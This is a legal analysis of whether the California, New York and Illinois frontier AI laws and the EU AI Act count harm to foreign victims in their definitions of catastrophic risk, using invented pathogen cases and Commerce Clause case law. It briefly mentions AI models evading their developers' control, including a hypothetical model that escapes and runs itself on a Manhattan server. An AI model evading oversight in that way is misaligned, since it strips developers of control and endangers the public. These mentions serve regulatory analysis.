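# Whose harms frontier AI laws count when they define catastrophic risk

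## The laws compared and the places where a border can enter them

Frontier AI laws put duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and the European Union covers the same kind of model in a chapter of its AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Lawmakers wrote these rules with very large accidents and attacks in mind, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, and each law defines the harm it guards against. The US state laws set thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Whether a harm counts toward the 50 people may also depend on where those people are.

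In the three state laws, a *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A *foundation model* is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks; the models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The count includes the original training run, fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained such a model or has started to. If the developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a *large frontier developer*, and most of the duties apply to it. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries *systemic risk*, the EU's term for the large-scale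 dangers of the most capable models. The Act calls the company behind the model a *provider*.

The state laws mostly require companies to produce documents, and none forbids a company to release a model because it is dangerous. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the think tank AEI, identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common ground. The California law, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is typical. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report on each new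 model. Frontier developers of every size must report *critical safety incidents*, the events the law treats as serious enough to report to the state, and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

Nearly all of this depends on how the laws define *catastrophic risk*. If a kind of harm falls outside the definition, a developer has no duty under these laws to assess it or plan for it, however many people it might kill. Incident reporting covers a little more, since the theft of a model or the loss of control over it counts as an incident once it has caused a single death or bodily injury.

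### When the laws take effect

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law firm Goodwin called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act has applied since January 1, 2026.

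New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. She also negotiated a rewrite with lawmakers, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the December text and replaced it with a new article whose definitions are almost identical to California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a date still listed in Public.Law's copy of the code, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, which the publisher checked in mid-November 2026.

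Some descriptions of New York's law still use the earlier text. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, lists a threshold of 100 people and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. The amended law instead sets the threshold at more than fifty people and tests models by computing power alone.

According to the same briefing, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish a framework and begin annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires.

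The EU AI Act, the oldest of the four, entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

Congress could still displace the state laws (*preemption*), but it had not done so by the end of November 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main attempts up to then were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast also reported that the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was being revised so that stronger state laws would survive it.

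### Why the harm can fall far from the developer

The company that trains a model, the computers that run it, the person who misuses it and the people who get hurt can be in four different countries. Developers sell access over the internet, and the state laws require each transparency report to list the languages that the model supports, a requirement that assumes users will be varied. A trained model can also be stolen, because its *weights*, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, fit on ordinary storage devices. A thief who copies them can run the model wherever there is suitable hardware, and the developer cannot switch it off.

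The harm itself can also cross a border. A cyberattack can hit a hospital on another continent as easily as one nearby, and a contagious pathogen can spread between countries. In March 2020, about ten weeks after the first reports of the new coronavirus from Wuhan, the World Health Organization counted cases in 114 countries. A company in San Francisco could therefore comply with its home state's law and still have all of its model's victims live elsewhere.

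For a US state, harm outside its borders includes harm in other states, and part of the American argument over these laws is about state lines. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, told a panel in December 2026 that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over matters such as deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His own Utah proposal would nonetheless have AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. An Illinois law that counts deaths outside the state would face different legal objections over a death in Ohio than over one in Kenya.

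### Four clauses

A border can enter a frontier AI law at four points. People who call a law "extraterritorial" or "domestic" are often thinking of only one.

The *application clause* determines which developers or models the law binds and what link they need to the territory. New York's covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the California law has no such sentence. California's definition of a frontier developer mentions no place either, so on its face it covers a company in Paris or Hangzhou as well as one in San Francisco. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes the words "in whole or in part in this State", but only in the duty to file a disclosure statement with basic facts about the company. New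 York's application clause is narrower than its harm clause, because the law covers only models connected to New York but, on the face of the text, counts harm to victims with no connection to the state.

The *harm clause* sets which deaths, injuries and losses count, and how many are required. It may contain a *territorial limit*, wording that counts only harm inside the regulating jurisdiction, or harm to its people or market. The EU AI Act combines its harm clause with its clause on who is bound in the opposite way from New York's law. It binds a provider from any country that places a model on the Union market, but its definition of systemic risk refers to impact on that market.

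The *reporting clause* sets which officials a developer must tell, and how quickly. California developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York developers report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois developers report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. California's reporting clause is narrower than its harm clause, which requires a developer to treat a risk to 51 people as catastrophic without mentioning where they live. The law doesn't list any foreign government as a recipient of the reports.

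Under the *enforcement clause* in all three state laws, only the attorney general can take a developer to court. Civil penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California and, in New York and Illinois, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties are for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements, or breaking the company's own framework, not for the harm itself. They apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company must report incidents but faces no matching fine if it doesn't. As worded, the Illinois harm clause would count its 50 people anywhere in the world, but a bereaved family cannot sue under the Act, wherever it lives. The family might still have an ordinary negligence claim, since the state laws leave rights and remedies under other law unchanged.

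### Three cases

Three invented cases make the laws easier to compare. In each, a group gets expert-level help from a frontier model in making a pathogen, then releases it. In Case A, 200 people die, all in one country outside the regulating jurisdiction. In Case B, 60 people die across several countries, 5 of them in the regulating jurisdiction. In Case C, most people everywhere die.

| | Deaths in the regulating jurisdiction | Deaths elsewhere | Domestic share |
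|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| Case B | 5 | 55 | about 8% |
| Case C | most residents | most people | roughly the jurisdiction's share of world population |

The regulating jurisdiction is the one that wrote the law: Illinois for the Illinois Act, the United States for a federal bill, and the 27 member states for the EU Act. The *domestic share* is the fraction of the total harm that falls inside that jurisdiction. In Case C, it is about 0.15 percent for Illinois and between 5 and 6 percent for the EU, so nearly all the victims are outside any one legislature's jurisdiction, though some of its own constituents die too.

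The death tolls are set around the state threshold of more than 50 people. Cases A and B both exceed it if every death counts. With a territorial limit, no deaths count in Case A and only five count in Case B, so both fall below it. Case C exceeds the threshold with or without the limit. Case B is probably the most realistic of the three, because a contagious disease that kills dozens of people is unlikely to stay entirely inside or entirely outside the regulating state.

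A pathogen also suits the comparison because the state laws list expert-level assistance with a biological weapon by name, so there is no need to argue over whether the model acted on its own or had escaped its developer's control. To avoid other disputes, the example assumes that the developer is a large one and that its model is available in every jurisdiction compared. It also assumes that the model's help was material and that the group could not have found substantially the same information in public sources, because the state laws exclude risks from information already available outside foundation models. All the deaths come from a single release because the threshold applies to a "single incident".

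Cases A and B also assume that everyone the pathogen seriously harms dies and that property damage stays below $1 billion. The state laws count serious injuries together with deaths, and an outbreak that killed 5 people in Illinois could easily put another 50 in intensive care there. Those casualties alone would meet the threshold, so the foreign victims would not affect the result.

In each case, a developer has to decide before anything happens whether the event belongs among the risks its framework covers. Catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk", so this is a judgment about the future, made when nobody knows which of the three cases a dangerous model would lead to, if any. After the event, the developer has to decide whether it must report what happened, and to whom. In Case C only the first decision is of much use, because the office that should receive the report may have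 no staff left.

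## What the California, New York and Illinois definitions count

California defines catastrophic risk in a single subdivision of its act, and New York and Illinois copied the definition almost word for word. The definition sets conditions on the risk, the harm and the model's behavior. None of them concerns the victims' location, residence or citizenship.

### California's definition, clause by clause

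The definition begins with "a foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a harm. The act, as AGORA reproduces it, defines neither *foreseeable* nor *material*. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. The model's contribution to the harm must also be material, so only correcting the spelling in an attacker's plans would not qualify. Because the list of activities includes storage, the definition also covers the risk that someone steals a copy of a model from the developer's servers and runs it in another country.

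The harm must then reach a minimum size, in people or in property. For people, the threshold is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet it. Legislative staff often shortened this to "more than 50 deaths" in their summaries, which is stricter than the act itself. The act does not define *people* or limit it with a qualifier such as "in this state" or "residents of California".

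The property threshold is more than $1 billion in damage or loss. Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen trade secrets could count as well as burned buildings. A separate section excludes any loss in the value of equity, so a fall in a company's share price after an attack does not count. Lost wages and lost business make up much of the economic cost of a pandemic, but they are not clearly "damage to, or loss of, property". The property threshold has no territorial wording, but in practice an attack would have to destroy more houses to reach $1 billion in a country where houses are cheaper.

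All of the harm must arise from "a single incident", which can matter when an attack crosses borders. Suppose that a group gets help once from a frontier model, then releases a pathogen in four countries over a month, killing 15 people in each. The total is 60 deaths if the whole attack is one incident, but if each release is a separate incident, none comes near 51. The act does not define *incident*, and there is a reasonable argument for either reading. The act describes an incident "involving a frontier model" doing something dangerous, and the model helped only once, which supports treating the attack as one incident. But a draft from July 2025 covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and lawmakers later deleted "scheme, or course of conduct". A court could infer that they no longer wanted to add up the separate parts of one scheme.

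The model itself must do one of the following:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list leaves out many harms a reader might expect the act to cover. If a criminal gang used a frontier model to write code for an attack on hospital networks and 200 patients died, their deaths would normally fall outside the definition because people controlled the attack. The July 2025 draft would have included them because it covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". It makes no difference whether the hospitals are in California or another country.

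The reference to murder and other crimes seems to cover killings abroad, because the condition is whether the conduct would constitute the crime if a human had committed it, not whether a particular court could hear the case. Someone could argue that a killing in Kenya is not murder under California law because California could not prosecute it, but that argument seems weak.

### The exclusions

The act excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. This matches the advice of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047, that lawmakers concentrate on *marginal risk*, the danger that models add to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. The act does not specify where, or in which language, the information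 has to be accessible. An English-language journal article is public, but someone who reads only Urdu might learn a great deal from a model that translates and explains it. It is unclear whether that explanation is "substantially similar" to the article.

Another exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

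The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" is the one most likely to affect people abroad. If the US armed forces used a frontier model in a lawful foreign operation and the model killed people without meaningful human oversight, its developer would not have to treat those deaths as a catastrophic risk. The act does not specify whether *lawful* refers only to US law or also to international law. American military operations take place mostly outside the United States, so the exclusion mainly removes foreign victims, though it does not mention them. Foreign governments have no equivalent exclusion, so the risk that another country's army might use a model to build a chemical weapon still counts.

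### The New York and Illinois texts

The main sentence of New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, differs from California's only in spelling out "fifty" and omitting the figure in parentheses after "one billion dollars". The version of the Illinois bill that the state Senate engrossed (the official text including the Senate's amendments) has "50 people" and "$1,000,000,000", according to the Illinois General Assembly. All three define property the same way and, apart from punctuation and the word "or" between items, have the same lists of model conduct and the same exclusions within the definition.

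The New York and Illinois texts both keep California's phrase "theft by false pretense", although New York's penal law uses the term "larceny" for theft. New York also repeats California's separate section on equity, changing "does not count" to "shall not count".

The provisions around the definition differ only slightly among the three states. In Illinois, giving a third party access to a model mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" it is not deployment, while the California and New York exceptions cover only developing and evaluating. This difference could affect a model that a company shares with a foreign university, but the harm clause would probably still apply because it also covers the developer's own development and storage of the model. New York's application clause limits which models the law covers but does not limit whose deaths count.

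### Where the thresholds came from

The casualty threshold changed several times before the three states settled on the same number. The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed defined *critical harm* to include "mass casualties" caused by a weapon, but didn't define "mass casualties". The definition also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

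SB 1047 also limited critical infrastructure to systems whose loss would seriously weaken security, public health or safety in the state. A cyberattack that blacked out Nairobi would not have counted as an attack on critical infrastructure, although it might have qualified as a crime committed by the model. SB 53 has no equivalent phrase.

The table gives the thresholds in each text and applies them to the two invented cases whose outcomes depend on numbers. In Case A, 200 people die, all outside the regulating state. In Case B, 60 people die, 5 of them inside the regulating state.

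| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "mass casualties", no number | at least $500 million, but not for weapons | probably counts | unclear |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | counts | does not count |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | counts | counts |
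| RAISE Act, first signed December 2025 | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | counts | does not count |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | counts | counts |
| Illinois SB 315, engrossed text | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | counts | counts |

Lawmakers and governors explained some of these changes but not the numbers. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models and wasn't based on evidence about how AI was developing. The passages reprinted in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, contain no objection to the size of the harm. The committee linked SB 53's new definition to the working group's advice on marginal risk and said the threshold of 100 people would capture "only the most dire situations". Marginal risk is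 a reason to choose some model capabilities over others, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 100 people rather than 20 or 1,000.

The bill returned to the committee on September 11, 2025. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said members had "substantially amended" it on the Assembly floor, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's second analysis lists 13 amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added the exclusions for public information, equity losses and lawful federal activity.

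The list does not include the cut from 100 people to 50, which would not have fitted there because it makes the law broader. The committee gave no reason for the cut, but lawmakers may have accepted a lower number in exchange for covering fewer kinds of dangerous conduct.

New York lowered its victim threshold when it adopted California's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul as writing, when she signed the first version, that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The law firm says the later amendments addressed her concerns by aligning the act with California's. According to MultiState, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with the California law before she reached a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. Her quoted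 objection was to the clarity of the duties, not to the number of victims, so the lower threshold seems to have been a by-product of that alignment.

This history affects Case B, because its 60 deaths would fall short of a threshold of 100 even though all of them counted.

### Running Cases A and B

Both cases meet the definition in all three states. The next table lists each condition and a change to the facts that would put each case outside the definition.

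| Condition | Why Cases A and B meet it | A change that would put them outside |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | The developer could have learned from testing that the model gives this kind of help | No reasonable developer would have anticipated the danger |
| Material contribution | The group depended on the model's help | The group already had the skills and used the model for minor tasks |
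| More than 50 people | 200 people die in Case A and 60 in Case B | 50 or fewer people die or suffer serious injury |
| Single incident | There is one release | There are several smaller releases, and each is a separate incident |
| Listed conduct | The model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon | The same number die in a cyberattack that people direct |
| Public information | The group could not find similar instructions elsewhere | Published papers already contain them |
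| Lawful federal activity | A private group carries out the attack | The deaths result from a lawful US government operation |

All of these changes have the same effect at home and abroad. Moving every victim in Case A from Kenya to California, or making them all US citizens, would not alter any row. In Case B, the 55 deaths outside the state exceed the threshold without the 5 inside it.

The lack of a geographic limit also simplifies the developer's assessment. Before releasing a model, the developer has to estimate whether the model could materially help someone cause more than 50 casualties, without predicting which countries an outbreak would reach, which would be very hard for a contagious disease.

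### The argument for counting only Californians

A developer could argue that *people* means only people in California. One of the act's opening findings refers to the benefits of AI "for Californians and the California economy", and others refer to protection of "the public" and "public safety". A state legislature ordinarily works for its own public, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, cannot organize an evacuation in another country. On this view, the harm clause mentions no place because lawmakers thought the place was obvious.

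The findings support this argument less than they first seem to, because "Californians" appears only in the finding about benefits. The finding about catastrophic risks lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control without naming a place. Lawmakers could have written "Californians" there too, as they have in other AI laws. For example, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a summary for senators before their final vote, describes an existing state law on training data that covers AI systems "made publicly available to Californians".

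The act also requires courts to construe it liberally in line with its purposes, but this supports a broad reading only if the purpose is to prevent catastrophes in general. Someone who thinks the purpose is to protect Californians could cite the same requirement for a narrow one.

The legislative record favors the wider reading. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, relied on the working group's warning about risks with consequences "for the state and beyond", which his office quoted in the Senate analysis. In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that a frontier model could "design the next pandemic" and described an MIT exercise in which students without specialized training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. A pandemic is by definition international, so lawmakers were considering a harm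 that would kill mostly people outside California. These analyses are not part of the law, but California courts consult such documents when a statute's wording is ambiguous.

The act's whistleblower protections offer a better argument for the narrow reading. They cover certain employees who disclose information to the attorney general, a federal authority or specified people inside the company. One ground for protection is reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". If "the public" means the public of California, an employee who learned that a model could help kill 200 people in Kenya would not be protected on this ground.

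Even if that is right, it limits the whistleblower rule, not the definition. The Labor Code section repeats the whole definition of catastrophic risk, again without naming a place, and then adds danger to the public as a condition. Lawmakers would have had less reason to add that condition if a catastrophic risk were always a danger to Californians. This isn't conclusive, since they may have added it to require that the danger be "specific and substantial".

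The phrase also looks like standard whistleblower language. In a letter reprinted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis, business groups that opposed parts of the bill noted that federal laws already protect employees who report similar dangers. They complained that the test was too subjective but did not mention the location of the danger. The Senate analysis justified the protections by citing the "millions, if not billions, of people" whom dangerous development practices could affect, a range that extends well beyond California's roughly 39 million residents.

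An employee in the Kenya example would probably have another way to report, because the act also protects disclosures about violations of its main chapter. If the definition includes foreign victims and the company left the risk out of its framework because the likely victims were foreign, the employee could report the omission as a violation.

The narrow reading is therefore possible, but the text supports it only weakly. A developer would have a better chance arguing separately that the Constitution limits what a state may do about harm outside its borders. New York's findings on risk and reporting are close copies of California's and refer to "the public" in the same general way, so the narrow reading is no stronger there.

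### Whether developers' own definitions add a border

Large frontier developers write their own frameworks, so a company could in theory add a geographical limit that the Legislature left out. Their published thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, not who would suffer. The July committee analysis quotes two examples from 2025. Google's threshold for cyberattacks was whether a model could significantly help with high-impact attacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI's threshold in biology was whether a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Neither mentions a country, and a geographical limit would be odd, because a model that can teach a novice to make a pathogen can do so wherever the novice releases it.

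Some companies have also set a threshold for the harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defined *severe harm* as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It had no territorial limit, but its threshold was far higher than the states', so Case A, with 200 deaths, would not meet it. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic described catastrophic risks more loosely, as risks that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". Anthropic did not specify where the casualties would be in the letter, which the California Legislature reprinted in its floor analysis.

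California requires a company's framework to address catastrophic risk as the act defines it, so the company cannot substitute a narrower definition of its own. A framework that covered only American deaths, or only disasters with thousands of victims, would leave out risks that the act requires it to address. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". The developer could also violate the act by announcing that its model posed no catastrophic risk when it meant only that the likely victims were abroad, because the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would have a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

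## Whether a US state may act against harm outside its borders

A state legislature can define catastrophic risk so that victims in Kenya count, but a court can refuse to enforce the definition. US states have wide power over what happens in their own territory and much less over what happens elsewhere. A developer could therefore challenge a frontier law's application clause by arguing that the developer's links to the state are too weak for the state to regulate it. It could also challenge the harm clause by arguing that the state has no legitimate reason to protect people who live elsewhere.

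### Which developers each law reaches

New York's law covers a model only if it is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and this test applies to each model separately. If a San Francisco company trains a model in Texas and sells access to customers in Buffalo, the law covers that model. If the company keeps another model for its own staff in San Francisco, the law doesn't cover it, and the company need not send New York the quarterly summary of risks from using it. That could change if the model escaped and ran itself on a server in Manhattan, because it would then arguably be "operating" partly in New York.

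Under section 1428 of the amended act, in the bill text from the New York State Legislature, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until they have filed a disclosure statement with the new state office and paid a share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, main address, New York offices, major owners and three contacts. A large developer from any country must file one if it wants customers in New York.

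California's law has no such limit, and DLA Piper (2025) was unsure whether any developer would be covered by one state's law but not the other's. One example would be a Paris company that blocked every user in both states, which only California's text covers.

The Illinois text is closer to California's, because only its disclosure filing depends on a link to the state. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law's scope in terms of computing power. In LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, the other main duties apply to large frontier developers without mention of a place.

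| | Company that sells a model to users in the state | Foreign company that blocks users in the state | Model used only inside a company's offices in another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | covered | covered on the text | covered on the text |
| New York | covered | not covered | not covered |
| Illinois | covered | covered on the text, except for the disclosure filing | covered on the text, except for the disclosure filing |

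Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads all three laws more simply, as covering any developer whose models people in the state can use. That would include every major frontier developer in the world. This is a sensible prediction of how far courts will decide the laws reach, although neither the California nor the Illinois text mentions users.

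### California's presumption against reaching outside the state

When a California statute does not specify where it applies, the state's courts presume that it does not govern events outside California, unless its language, purpose, subject matter or history shows that the Legislature intended otherwise.

In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona sued Oracle, a software company then based in California, for unpaid overtime. The court applied California's overtime law to the full days and weeks they had worked in California. It refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to overtime they had worked in other states. The court held that the violation was the failure to pay, not any decision Oracle may have made at its California headquarters.

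In *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999), investors accused a California company and its officers of manipulating its share price. The defendants argued that only investors who had bought their shares in California could sue under the state's securities law. The court disagreed because the alleged manipulation had taken place in California, and the presumption against applying state law to conduct outside the state does not stop people elsewhere from suing over misconduct inside it.

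Under these decisions, a court first has to identify the conduct that the statute regulates. A developer violates California's frontier law by failing to publish a framework, follow it or report an incident. If the developer is based in San Francisco, these violations happen in California, wherever a group later releases a pathogen. The presumption would therefore not remove the 200 foreign deaths in Case A from the definition. Those deaths are part of the risk that the company has to assess, and it does so in its own offices.

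The presumption is much more helpful to the Paris company that blocks Californian users, because it trains its models and writes its documents in France. The attorney general could reply that the Legislature defined a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, without mentioning place. But the presumption exists for statutes that don't mention place, so a court would probably require some connection to California, such as customers there.

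The highest courts of New York and Illinois apply similar presumptions. The Illinois version could cause serious problems for the state's frontier AI law. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court asked whether the disputed events had occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, and it rejected consumer fraud claims by customers in other states even though the insurer was based in Illinois. A San Francisco developer would argue that it writes its framework and trains its models in California. Illinois could answer that a duty to report to an Illinois agency is performed in Illinois. This answer works better for incident reports than for audits of the company's work in its California laboratory.

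### The dormant Commerce Clause

If a statute applies, the developer can still argue that it is unconstitutional. The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. The Supreme Court has long read it as also limiting the states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This implied limit is called the *dormant Commerce Clause*.

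A state law that discriminates against businesses from other states is almost always invalid. A neutral law fails the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Challengers have also argued for a separate rule against state laws that control business in other states.

The word "local" is a problem for a harm clause that counts harm to people everywhere. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court considered an Illinois takeover law that required anyone making a public offer for a company's shares to register the offer with the Illinois Secretary of State, who could hold a hearing and block it. The law could apply even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. MITE, a company based in Connecticut that wanted to buy an Illinois company, sued. Illinois argued that the law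 protected investors.

Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, accepted that Illinois could protect its own investors but wrote that "the State has no legitimate interest in protecting nonresident shareholders". No benefit therefore offset the law's burden on sales in other states, and the law failed the *Pike* test. In a part of the opinion that a majority did not join, White also wrote that a state may not regulate commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders.

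If a judge applied *Edgar*'s reasoning about nonresident shareholders to people in Kenya, the 200 deaths in Case A would count for nothing. In Case B, the judge would weigh 5 deaths instead of 60. The Court limited *Edgar* five years later in *CTS v. Dynamics*, where it upheld an Indiana takeover law that covered only companies chartered in Indiana. It accepted that Indiana had an interest in how its own corporations treated their shareholders. It also noted that the law would affect a substantial number of Indiana residents each time it applied. A challenger could use that point in Case A, where no resident is hurt.

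*Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) contains the broadest version of the rule against a state controlling business elsewhere. Connecticut required brewers to affirm that their prices for Connecticut wholesalers were no higher than their prices in the three neighboring states. This tied a brewer's prices in Massachusetts to its prices in Connecticut, and the Court struck the law down. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that courts should consider whether the "practical effect" of a law was to control conduct beyond the state's borders, and what would happen if many states adopted similar laws. For years afterwards, companies used *Healy* to challenge state laws unrelated to prices.

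### What survived the pork case

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected that broad use of *Healy*. California voters had banned in-state sales of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. California buys nearly all its pork from other states, so in practice the law determined how farmers in Iowa and North Carolina housed their pigs. The producers argued that a state law with this practical effect was almost automatically invalid.

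All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that "many (maybe most) state laws" have the practical effect of controlling behavior elsewhere. He read *Healy* and the earlier price cases as decisions about protectionism, in which states had tried to take away a competitive advantage from businesses elsewhere. California treated its own pig farmers the same as those in other states, so those cases didn't help the producers.

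The justices left some territorial limits in place. Gorsuch distinguished *Edgar* as a case about a law that directly regulated transactions wholly outside the state, among people with no connection to the state. Lower courts still enforce a limit of this kind. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against a Minnesota law on price increases for generic drugs because the law controlled sales between companies outside Minnesota.

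The producers also argued under *Pike* that California had no legitimate interest in the welfare of pigs in other states. The justices split on this and did not resolve it. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges could not weigh a moral benefit against an economic cost, and that voters should make the choice. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan reached the same result because they thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The other four justices thought the producers had shown one and would have sent the case back for a lower court to do the weighing. So voters may regulate sales in their own state because they morally object to what happens in another, at least if the burden is not too great. No majority held that protecting strangers elsewhere is a "local benefit", and the Court did not overrule *Edgar*.

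A state could describe its interest in a frontier law in similar terms. Californians may not want a company in their state to help kill 200 people in another country, just as they did not want shops in their state to sell the meat of badly treated pigs. This claim is in some ways stronger than the one about pigs, because much of the dangerous work takes place in California.

### Limits on state action abroad

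The cases so far concern harm in other states. Courts apply stricter rules when a state law affects other countries. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a California property tax on Japanese shipping containers because the same owner could be taxed in both Japan and California, and because the tax prevented the federal government from "speaking with one voice" on foreign trade.

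The Court later limited that argument in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994). Britain and other trading partners had objected for years to California's use of multinational companies' worldwide income to calculate their state tax. The Court upheld the tax because Congress had known of the dispute and had not banned the practice. Statements of executive branch policy could not defeat the tax because they lacked the force of law. A state defending a frontier act would rely on this ruling if a president had criticized the act but Congress had not overridden it.

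States also may not conduct their own foreign policy. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Court refused to let Oregon deny an inheritance to people in East Germany because of how their government treated property. To apply the Oregon law, state judges had to assess foreign governments. Under the frontier laws, a developer has to estimate how many people an attack could kill, but no one has to judge the government those people live under.

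*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the most useful foreign-affairs case for a developer because it concerned a disclosure law. To help Holocaust survivors and their heirs collect unpaid claims, California required insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four, even though it applied only to insurers doing business in California. The Court held that the law conflicted with the president's foreign policy of settling such claims through a voluntary process, which he had set out in agreements with Germany, Austria and France.

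A developer would need to identify a comparable agreement, or a federal statute that the frontier law obstructs. For example, if the United States signed a treaty to exchange AI incident reports in secret with other governments, a state law requiring companies to publish the same facts would be at risk of preemption. The current texts reduce this risk. They exclude lawful activity of the federal government. New York also lets developers redact published documents to protect US national security, and exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law.

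### How a developer could attack the laws

A developer's best argument would concern models it does not sell in the state. In the pork case, farmers could avoid California's rules by selling their meat elsewhere. A company in Seattle cannot divide its research by state as easily. It has one set of safety tests and one security system for its model weights, so a framework written for Illinois will determine what its staff do in Seattle. Where a law also covers models used only inside the company, the state is not setting a condition on a product sold to its residents.

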